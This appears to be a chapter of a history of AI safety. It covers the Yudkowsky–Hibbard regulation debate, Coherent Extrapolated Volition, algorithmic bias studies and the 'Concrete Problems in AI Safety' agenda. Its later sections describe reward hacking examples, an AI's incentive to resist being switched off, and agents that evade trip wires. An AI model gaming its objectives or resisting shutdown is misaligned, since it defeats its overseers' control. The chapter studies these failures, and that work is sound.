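This answer assumes that people who want power for themselves won't be able to build a controllable superintelligence, and that people who can build one won't want power for themselves. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who mastered such a difficult art would use it for something so "small and mean". He had recently concluded that a machine's intelligence is no guide to its goals, yet he still expected highly skilled people to be decent. Even decent builders may not be in charge. For example, many of the best physicists of their generation built the atomic bomb, but the government that paid for it decided where to drop it.

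Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected them all:

- AIs are just powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same technology.
- AI improves gradually, with no sudden leap by a single project.
- Anyone can make an AI do anything, because giving it a morality is easy.
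- Government employees can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
- The public has a real conflict of interest with the builders, and this matters more than the builders' greater competence.

He wrote that if AI turned out to be like this, he might dismiss it as "ordinary politics". He was worried about AIs that could suddenly improve themselves into superintelligences. This shows he knew powerful organisations might use lesser AIs in ways that harmed other people, but had decided such AIs were not his concern.

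Hibbard denied holding several of these assumptions. He had never said that safe AI would be easy to build or regulate. But he pointed out that Americans expected government employees to inspect nuclear power stations, and that the country had stopped building new ones when the public came to doubt their safety. He thought regulation might fail, but that unsafe AI was certain without it.

The list looks different in 2026, and each man was right about a different part of the problem. Progress has been gradual and shared among several companies, and computing resources matter enormously, which makes the owners' purposes more important. But giving an AI a reliable morality has not been easy, and officials cannot determine a model's goals by inspecting its design.

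### The argument on SL4

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that the disagreement was mostly about speed. Governments and outside experts would have time to inspect AI if it improved gradually, but not if one project made a radical discovery and its AI then rapidly improved itself. Goertzel expected something in between, and didn't find that very reassuring.

Hibbard, who quoted this in a message of 26 May, expected years or decades to pass between the first truly intelligent machines and the Singularity. He expected the public, prepared by science fiction, to become frightened during that time and demand action. He did not want regulation yet, and thought it would do more harm than good while nobody was close to building real intelligence. Other subscribers had objected that rules would slow honest projects and let outlaws win. Hibbard answered that outlaws would have to hide their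 computers and staff, while the American government could pay for a safe project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe Singularity more likely. He said that no supporter of regulation had yet managed to do so. Hibbard sent a draft on 29 May, warning that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. Under the draft, any machine that could learn and could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, as he had proposed in 2001.

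Most of the message dealt with enforcement. Chip factories are few and easy to find, so Hibbard proposed putting a control in every chip that had more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold power. The chips would detect when someone had linked many of them to work on one problem, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could allow only inspected computing centres to buy them. In his stricter version, the government would run the only large AI project. In the looser one, private companies could get licences, but inspectors would join their design teams and the designers would have to prove that their systems obeyed the rule. Treaties would ban military use of the largest learning machines, and an international body would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear materials.

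Yudkowsky attacked the goal itself with an early version of his smiley-face objection. Hibbard quoted him the next day as saying that the AI could satisfy the rule with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. Yudkowsky added that he would ban Hibbard's design if he were in the habit of proposing regulations. Hibbard replied that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice delighted him, but he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

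Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, and a law that required every powerful AI to have the same faulty goal could be worse than no law. But his objection doesn't apply to Hibbard's methods of enforcement. A government could use licences, inspectors and controls on chips to enforce some other safety requirement, or just to limit how much computing power anyone used, which doesn't require understanding an AI's morality. Hibbard's threshold was far too low, since a single advanced AI chip can now exceed it, but policy specialists later proposed many of the same measures.

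Some subscribers in the argument also thought little of voters. Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons, couldn't find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, so they did not deserve Hibbard's trust. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process and said the debate reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He selected short extracts from Atkins's and Yudkowsky's messages to post on his website, so they may make his opponents sound harsher than the full discussion did.

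Yudkowsky was right that a vote can't make a faulty design safe. But Hibbard was mainly concerned with whose interests the AI would serve, and people can object to someone else taking control of their future without understanding the mathematics. Some politicians had also begun to take an interest in advanced technology. A month before the critique, members of the House Science Committee discussed how nanotechnology might affect society at the *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Hibbard took SL4 subscribers' reaction to testimony before Congressman Brad Sherman's committee, probably at this hearing, as a sign that researchers would resist regulation because they saw it as interference with their work.

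### Safeguards against the programmers

Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that a fair way to choose an AI's values would not be hard to find. A year later, Yudkowsky proposed one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The AI would try to work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, he really wants box B. The AI would then act on the wishes that people's improved selves shared, and leave decisions open where they disagreed. Humanity could also use this first set of instructions to replace the whole arrangement with something better.

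Yudkowsky designed much of this to keep the programmers, himself included, from imposing their own wishes. He called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more of a vote than anyone else. Some people asked him about a man called Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky answered that he would delete each adviser's own name from their advice before reading it, so an adviser who couldn't tell him "give the world to me" would have no reason to tell him to listen to Dennis.

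He applied a similar test to himself by asking what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them not to trust their present beliefs and to consult the improved wishes of all humanity. They would presumably want him to do the same, so he should follow this advice too.

The programmers could switch the AI off before it took irrevocable control, but they could not steer it towards an outcome they liked. If the first attempt gave an unacceptable outcome, they might change the method and try again, but Yudkowsky thought three attempts should be about the limit. Choosing among three outcomes would give them only 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where a yes-or-no choice gives one bit. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome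 and answer only yes or no.

Yudkowsky admitted that the method might let 80% of humanity deprive the other 20% of their rights. One reader wanted guaranteed individual rights to prevent this, but Yudkowsky refused to write them in at the start. He thought that programmers who did so would be taking over the world, even with good intentions, and that he would get at least three out of any ten rights wrong. He hoped humanity would add a bill of rights itself.

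These would be serious restraints on a well-meaning team that had solved the technical problem, but the team would have to accept them voluntarily. The programmers would write the code, choose the Last Judge and decide whether to try again, and people outside the project would have no power to check any of it. A company or general who wanted to rule the world would build something else. Yudkowsky asked readers to suppose that they had filtered out all the projects run by people like Dennis, and wondered whether the remaining teams would have anything to fight about. His design does not address the political problem of filtering out those projects.

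Rivals who believe that an AI will count their wishes equally would have less reason to race against its builders or attack them, and Yudkowsky gave this as one of his aims. But they would need a way to verify the promise, which is a reason for the inspectors that Hibbard wanted.

When people asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda built an AI, he said it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He wrote that he would worry about terrorists after he finished worrying about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital, who were far more likely to build one first. He also wanted fewer debates about what humanity would choose, so he announced that SL4 subscribers could point out problems for free but would have to donate to the institute to discuss what kind of world his method would create. The price was $10 for 48 hours,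 $200 for a year, or $1,000 for the right to continue until the Singularity.

### Caplan on tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about lasting tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that also contains Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. Caplan asked why the worst regimes of the twentieth century had not lasted longer. One reason he gave was that dictators die, and their successors may not share their zeal. Stalin's successors ended the mass terror, and Mao's opened China to markets. Another was that people under a totalitarian government could see from freer and richer countries that life might be better.

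Technology and politics could remove both protections. A dictator whose doctors could stop ageing would need no successor, and a world government would leave its citizens no freer country to compare with their own. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

Caplan's argument relied on longer lives, surveillance and genetic screening rather than on superintelligence, but his work still makes it harder to blame the neglect of political danger on libertarian beliefs alone. Caplan is a libertarian and a colleague of Robin Hanson, and his distrust of the state led him to study tyranny. He also found a serious danger in longer life, one of the transhumanists' oldest hopes. A libertarian who fears governments can easily see why no government should be allowed to own a superintelligence, but may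 be slow to support a regulator, even when that is the obvious way to stop a company from owning one.

### From naming a danger to working on it

For misalignment, the Singularity Institute had a theory to develop, a list of unsolved problems and people who wanted to spend their careers on them, but it had nothing similar for the concentration of power. Someone working on that problem would have had to ask which organisations were likely to build the strongest AIs, how outsiders could find out whose orders an AI obeyed, and what a parliament could do if the head of government controlled one. Hibbard started on these questions in a few emails and said professionals would have to improve his answers, but the institute did not take up the work.

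Part of the reason was the belief that a sudden superintelligence would kill everyone before its owners could use it. If that belief was true, it made sense to put misalignment first. But it cannot explain the origin of Yudkowsky's hostility to regulation, which he already held in 1999, when he still expected superintelligence to be good. When he later concluded that it could be deadly, he kept the old opinion and found new arguments for it. A larger community would probably have included a few people who disagreed with him and had the time and money to work on the politics. In 2003 the institute was tiny, and its best-known critic on this subject, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, made his case by email.

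## Why were present-day harms largely left out?

The Singularity Institute argued with Hibbard about who would control a superintelligence, but it wrote much less about discrimination, surveillance, job losses and other harms from systems already in use. Other people had worried about such harms since the 1970s, some of them near Sunnyvale, where the extropians held their first conference.

### The computer-ethics tradition

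In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's own sentences into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat patients, which horrified him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to make certain decisions even if they can. He thought a judge or a therapist has to understand another person's life, and that a machine lacks the human experience this requires. He also feared that people who let a computer decide would stop feeling responsible for the outcome. His objection applies even to a program that works as its makers intended, so solving misalignment would not address it.

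Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American group, took up related concerns in the 1980s. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the group to a mailing list that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started in 1981 because they feared that a computer fault could set off a nuclear war. CPSR opposed President Reagan's planned missile shield and a military programme that funded AI to drive vehicles, assist pilots and manage naval battles. In 1984 three of its leaders argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", so nobody should rely on them where a mistake would be devastating. They raised this concern sixteen years before the Singularity Institute existed, but they feared that AI would not be capable enough for the tasks it was given.

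At its peak in 1988–89, CPSR had 3,100 members in 21 local chapters. Some campaigned for safer workplaces and workers' privacy. Others studied the FBI's plan to expand its national crime database and warned that it might produce false matches. Their 1988 report received public credit when the bureau dropped a feature for tracking the movements of people who had not been charged with a crime.

Research on algorithmic discrimination became an organised field later. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) finds that awareness of bias in data-driven systems grew from the mid-2000s, at first among specialists in data mining. Interest rose after the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 on a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled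 Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The program's maker replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups.

Both statements can be true. Suppose 50 of every 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in another. In each group, a program flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
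|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Chance that a harmless person gets flagged | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. A better program can't remove this conflict unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Otherwise, someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters more.

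Some of these harms are also small cases of misalignment. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, and found that it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its designers had trained it to predict medical costs as a proxy for illness, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Yudkowsky had warned about the same kind of mistake when he criticized Hibbard's plan to train an AI on smiling faces.

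### Why the two groups rarely met

Timing probably mattered most. When the Singularity Institute was choosing its problems, CPSR was in decline and the field of algorithmic discrimination had barely formed. CPSR was already shrinking when the extropian mailing list opened in 1991, had 1,800 members by 1995, and dissolved in 2013. The field of algorithmic discrimination took shape in the 2010s, and its main conference, now called FAccT, dates from 2017.

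The extropians also expected far more from computers than CPSR did. CPSR's members had credibility because they were experts who explained what computers could not do. The extropians looked forward to machines that could do everything and were planning for minds a million times faster than ours, so someone who kept pointing out software errors had little to offer them.

Politics also separated the extropians from critics such as Weizenbaum and CPSR. *Computing the Future* (1985), a special issue of the left-wing magazine *Science for the People*, included articles by Weizenbaum on computers in the military and by others on the health of chip workers and an American computer company's business in apartheid South Africa. Few extropians would have felt at home among these contributors. But CPSR had libertarian friends. In 1990, when it was short of money, the new Electronic Frontier Foundation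 gave it $275,000 to work on civil liberties online, the largest gift in CPSR's history. John Gilmore, one of the foundation's founders, was a libertarian and a cypherpunk, and the extropians invited the cypherpunks to their party in 1994.

The two circles had acquaintances in common, and both disliked government surveillance. Some of CPSR's founders thought civil liberties were the wrong subject for a group of computer scientists. Finn and DuPont quote Terry Winograd, a former president, who suggested in 1991 that the organisation might split, with one part working on civil liberties and the other becoming a "left-wing computer-professional community". The extropians had some reason to talk to the civil liberties part but hardly any to talk to the other, which was more likely to care about working conditions and inequality.

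### The reasons for looking past the present

The early safety community knew about these harms. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* begins with a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that this is impossible because it has hidden applicants' race from the algorithm. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that the algorithm may still be using information linked to race, such as past addresses, and that if its workings are too opaque, nobody may be able to tell. After a few pages, the chapter turns to whether machines can have moral status and how to make superintelligence good.

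Job losses got similar treatment. In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, Yudkowsky (2013) denied that AI was causing the high unemployment of the time. In his example, a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the same workers can make 15 of each and nobody has to lose a job. He mentioned Hanson's prediction that wages would eventually fall as machines replaced people, but insisted that this had not begun. He told a reader that he wrote the piece partly in the hope of luring young economists into studying the intelligence explosion.

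Hardly anyone in the early safety community made a full case for leaving out present-day harms. The community's writings and later defences suggest three reasons: people can recover from these harms, others already work on them, and few AI systems in the 2000s were capable enough to do much damage.

The argument that humanity can recover from present-day harms follows from Bostrom's definitions, which class discrimination and unemployment as endurable. It is sound for humanity as a whole but often false for individual victims, such as a patient who dies waiting for treatment. It also fails for surveillance, because Bostrom counted permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. By his own standard, mass surveillance tools deserved attention in 2002. They deserve more now because AI can sort through recordings that earlier secret police forces lacked the staff to examine.

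Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quote a blunter version of the argument. In 2023 an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as face recognition. Tegmark answered that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but it does not settle how people should divide their effort. Extinction would also end heart disease, and nobody concludes that cardiologists should stop work. The right division depends on how likely extinction is and how much one more person can do about it.

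Silva and Oduro object that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is defining it. They argue that anti-Black racism, which people used to justify slavery and colonialism, has been catastrophic by any reasonable standard. Bostrom's test also excluded both world wars, so it was not aimed at any one group. But it gives little weight to the destruction of a single people, and anyone who thinks such a loss matters in itself has good reason to reject his ranking.

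The claim that others were already working on present-day harms was only partly true in the 2000s. Courts, trade unions and civil rights groups dealt with discrimination and unfair dismissal, whatever technology an employer used, but few of them understood algorithms. Still, laws and large institutions existed to address those problems, while only a few people worked full-time on superintelligence. Someone who wanted to work where they were most needed could reasonably have chosen superintelligence.

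That is much harder to say today. At ten leading conferences, Silva and Oduro counted 318 papers on AI ethics and 34 on AI safety in 2020, compared with 1,213 on ethics and 1,282 on safety in 2025. The argument may still apply to particular topics, since only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 through 2025 were mainly about deceptive AI, controlling an uncooperative AI, testing for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. But companies and institutes publish much of that work themselves, so the conference counts are incomplete.

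A program can do harm without being capable if an institution trusts it, and people who expected danger to grow with intelligence were likely to overlook this. In 2003 no AI could hold a conversation or write a working program, but CPSR had already complained that the FBI's database would be unreliable. American lenders had used automated systems to assess mortgages since the mid-1990s, though with simpler methods than machine learning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky set their mortgage example "in the near future", although lenders had by then used a cruder version for some fifteen years.

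This reason no longer applies. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and it included effects on jobs among the risks it assessed.

### Who writes with whom

Safety and ethics researchers now often study the same language models. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) tests whether they also work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published by 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classed 2,874 as safety papers and 2,959 as ethics papers because each matched only that field's keywords, and the other 609 as mixed. They then built a network linking coauthors, limited to the 4,564 authors with more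 than one paper.

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same field, compared with about half if authors had chosen partners at random from two groups of these sizes. The separation among specialists is therefore real. But 51% of authors had a mixed record, and the published percentages match a calculation with only two groups. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left mixed authors out of this figure or to have assigned each to a side. If so, the figure is accurate for specialists but probably overstates the division among everyone else.

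Another of Roytburg and Miller's measures shows a smaller gap. They counted a safety researcher and an ethics researcher as connected if a chain of at most five co-authorships linked them. By this measure, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the researchers' labels at random.

They also warn in their abstract that 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The underlying analysis measured authors rather than papers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. With shuffled field labels, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this research network however it is divided, so we can learn little about safety and ethics in particular from this result.

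Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they did not measure whether researchers who never wrote a paper together still read and cited each other. Their data also begin in 2020, long after the early community had settled its priorities. The study shows that the two fields stayed separate even after they had the same systems to study, but it can't show what caused the separation.

### What counts as safety

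Silva and Oduro compared what AI safety and AI ethics papers cover, using language models to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. They defined safety as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, and ethics as work on harms that AI does to people and groups. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11.3% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics papers. Automated measurements were used in 93.8% of the safety papers, and only about 1% studied people. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

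The definitions produce part of this result, as Silva and Oduro admit. They told the models to class most work on social bias as ethics, so papers about race were bound to be scarce under safety. The number of safety papers that mention race also depends on this choice, because the papers most likely to mention race had already been classed as ethics, but Silva and Oduro consider that number independent of it.

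Their check on vocabulary is more convincing. They found 254 papers that focused on race and checked whether each abstract described the harm in the language of safety or of ethics, regardless of how the paper had been classified. Only three used the language of safety, even partly. Some of the others were about safety measures. For example, researchers found that filters meant to remove toxic language can penalise speakers of African American English, and presented this as an ethical problem. A filter that does this isn't working properly, so even safety researchers who care only about how well filters work have a reason to study it.

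Silva and Oduro link the omission to the movement's transhumanist origins, following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's "TESCREAL" thesis. Counting recent conference papers cannot test this explanation, since a field could reach the same narrow scope because of its funders, its methods or the benchmarks available.

The same pattern appears in company rules. AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues list the frameworks of 12 companies, and Silva and Oduro find that only two cover discrimination. NVIDIA's includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent committee to approve any model with the highest risk score. Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use. Most of the others concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that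 acts or improves itself without human control.

Cohere made the opposite omission. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 10% for its coverage of known risks, largely because it had explicitly excluded those weapons and loss of control. The criticism was fair, since Cohere gave little justification for ignoring dangers that could kill a great many people. But a company that leaves out discrimination seldom has to justify that choice.

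A company may test for discrimination even if its framework leaves it out. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that Cohere also published the results of a standard bias test in the document describing its model. But publishing a score doesn't commit a company to act on a bad result, whereas a framework can commit it to add safeguards or delay a release.

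Governments have recently accepted a similar division of labour. Roytburg and Miller complained that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report largely neglected bias and fairness. Bengio and colleagues, who produce the series, say that the 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and that the 2026 edition left them out to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They expect other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, to cover the rest. The old argument that others are already working on these harms has become an official reason for leaving them out, but it holds only if those others have enough money and influence to do the work.

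### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many ethics researchers object to the neglect of present-day harms and also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI is harming now. In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds to that demand.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They assigned participants to four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits,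 and the fourth read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people take the risk more seriously. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

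One result from the second experiment pointed the other way: people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi were therefore right to conclude that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, though a small effect remains possible. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

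These experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. People can rate every danger on a list highly, but a foundation with a fixed budget, a doctoral student picking a subject, or a parliament with time for one bill has to choose among them. Reading a few headlines is also different from being exposed to years of speeches and lobbying. The experiments therefore don't show whether concern about extinction has taken money or researchers away from present harms.

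Grants to one group suggest that warnings of extinction need not draw money away from work on present-day harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, a few months after leading AI scientists' warnings of extinction were widely reported, the foundation gave it $1.33 million over three years. The warnings may have helped the group by making funders notice AI, or it might have received even more without them. Finding out would require following the budgets of many funders over several years and establishing what each would otherwise have supported.

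## What changed when machine learning researchers joined?

The early safety community lacked ethics researchers, and before 2014 it also had hardly any leading machine learning researchers. Many leading machine learning researchers who had heard of superintelligence considered it science fiction. By the end of 2016, several of them were working on misalignment, the community's central worry. They wrote about office robots and video games instead of posthumans, and they wanted problems they could test on existing systems.

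### Russell and Puerto Rico

The most influential newcomer was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had written the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. In 2014, the year Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Russell began to argue in public that a very capable machine gives you exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. Suppose you tell a self-driving taxi only to reach the airport as fast as possible. Its objective doesn't include speed limits or your comfort, so it will break any limit and sacrifice any amount of comfort to save one second. This argument doesn't depend on expecting uploading or any other particular future.

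*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety to an old concern about a singularity and a newer one about machine learning in critical infrastructure. Russell could talk to people who cared only about the newer concern.

He and his colleagues at Berkeley also found a way to study the old fear that an AI would resist being switched off. In their model, a robot is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose it thinks its plan has an 80% chance of gaining the owner 10 points and a 20% chance of losing the owner 20. Going ahead without asking is worth 4 points on average. If the robot waits, and the owner switches it off whenever the plan is bad, the average rises to 8. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain of the owner's wishes, and weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

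In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity that Max Tegmark had founded with Jaan Tallinn and others, invited several dozen people to a meeting in Puerto Rico. Yudkowsky, Hanson, Hibbard and Bostrom came, and so did Russell, the founders of DeepMind and a number of university researchers. An open letter published around the same time called for research on how to get AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) counted 8,600 signatures in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The letter did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and the list of research priorities attached to it included jobs, law, privacy and weapons. Many people could sign it without agreeing with Bostrom, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many researchers shared his fears.

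Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. About 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the institute awarded roughly $7 million to 37 of them, some of it from Open Philanthropy. Ten years earlier, Peter Thiel had matched gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000. The largest of the 2015 grants, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy and policy, but most of the recipients were academics who had never belonged to Bostrom's circle.

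The companies building AI also began hiring people to work on safety. Shane Legg, one of Yudkowsky's critics in 2008, had since co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. OpenAI opened in December 2015 with Musk among its backers. Within about two years, both had small safety teams whose members could test their ideas on some of the world's most advanced systems.

### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* became the best-known technical agenda of this period. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, but they had some ties to the existing safety community. One of them, Paul Christiano, had written a paper on logic with Yudkowsky in 2013 and held a grant from the Future of Life Institute. They also thanked Legg and several researchers from Bostrom's institute and MIRI for comments.

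Amodei and colleagues considered only accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer has an objective in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often, which requires what they called scalable oversight. Or the objective may be right, but the system may still behave badly because it experiments dangerously while learning or meets surroundings unlike those it was trained in. They illustrated all five problems with a robot that cleans an office.

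| Problem | What the robot might do | The older worry it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is faster | An AI makes paperclips out of people because its goal leaves them out |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | An AI that earns rewards for pleasing people seizes control of the reward |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because nobody can check every item | An AI satisfies people's quick reactions instead of their considered wishes |
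| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens | The first attempt goes wrong and nobody gets a second |
| Distributional shift | Use factory chemicals in an office | An AI that behaved well while it was weak behaves badly once it is strong |

**Side effects.** A programmer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty:

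score = reward for the task − λ × change to the surroundings

Here λ (lambda) sets how much weight the robot gives to not disturbing things. "Change" is hard to define. If the robot compares the office with how it looked that morning, it has a reason to stop other people from moving the chairs. It could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for a robot holding a heavy box. Limiting the robot's influence, measured in bits of information, also fails, because a button that cuts the power to a million homes has only two settings and so counts as one bit.

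This problem came directly from the early community. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, at Bostrom's institute, asked for help with the mathematics of "reduced impact", and Amodei and colleagues cited him. In 2017 a DeepMind team that included Legg turned the problem into a test in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds. In the test, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes it, the program has to get from one place to another without doing anything it can't undo.

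**Reward hacking.** Yudkowsky's only example was an imaginary superintelligence, but Amodei and colleagues could point to small programs that had already met their objectives in unintended ways. One evolutionary algorithm, meant to design a circuit that kept time, produced a radio that picked up a nearby computer's regular signal. The researchers suggested deliberately leaving a weakness in a system as a trip wire and stopping the system if it exploited the weakness. They added that a capable enough agent might notice the trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm, which is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

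**Scalable oversight.** The robot should clean the office well enough to satisfy a user who inspected it carefully for several hours, but nobody will spend that long checking each attempt. This goal is a much more modest version of Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should follow what people would want if they knew more. Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a program sees its reward in only 10% of its attempts, to test whether it can learn nearly as fast as one that always sees it.

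A year later Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments of which of two short clips looked better. In another task, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Companies later used the same technique to turn language models into chatbots people wanted to use. It helped make the models follow instructions and also made them far more profitable, so this safety research probably sped up AI development.

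Of these problems, **safe exploration** drew least on transhumanism. Roboticists had studied it for years, because a helicopter that learns by trial and error may crash. Amodei and colleagues asked whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. A machine can similarly avoid danger while learning by practising in a simulation, or by flying high enough for someone to rescue it.

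Yudkowsky's story about the tank detector that had learned to recognise cloudy days was an example of **distributional shift**. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 2% of words wrong in quiet rooms and 30% in noisy ones. If 90% of the test recordings are quiet, its average error in testing is 4.8%. If half of its customers are in noisy rooms, its average error in use will be 16%. Engineers can predict this by giving the noisy recordings more weight, but only if they have some. This limits what the method can do about superintelligence, because nobody has data from one.

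### The dangers outside the robot's office

Amodei and colleagues wrote that AI was likely to be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity". They thought people could discuss accidents productively without bringing up superintelligence, and that bringing it up could lead to vague speculation. They called Bostrom's institute and MIRI the "Futurist Community" in a short paragraph on related work.

The new agenda also dropped the assumption of a single decisive AI. In Yudkowsky's forecast, the first serious mistake would leave no chance to try again. Amodei and colleagues described advertising systems with faulty objectives, where a company could catch the fault in testing or replace the system after losing some revenue. They expected such mistakes to become more serious as systems grew more capable, and they admitted that the risk of larger accidents was hard to judge. The agenda probably spread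 because people could work together on its five problems whether they thought a superintelligence might arrive suddenly or would never arrive.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed "abuse" as a related problem outside its main five, along with privacy, fairness, security and policy, and gave the example of a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" to break into websites. It called work on all of these urgent. Yudkowsky had left such dangers aside because of his forecast about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues needed no such forecast, because they were experts in training machines and their five problems were about that. Their profession did not ignore misuse in general, since a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons collected more than 20,000 signatures.

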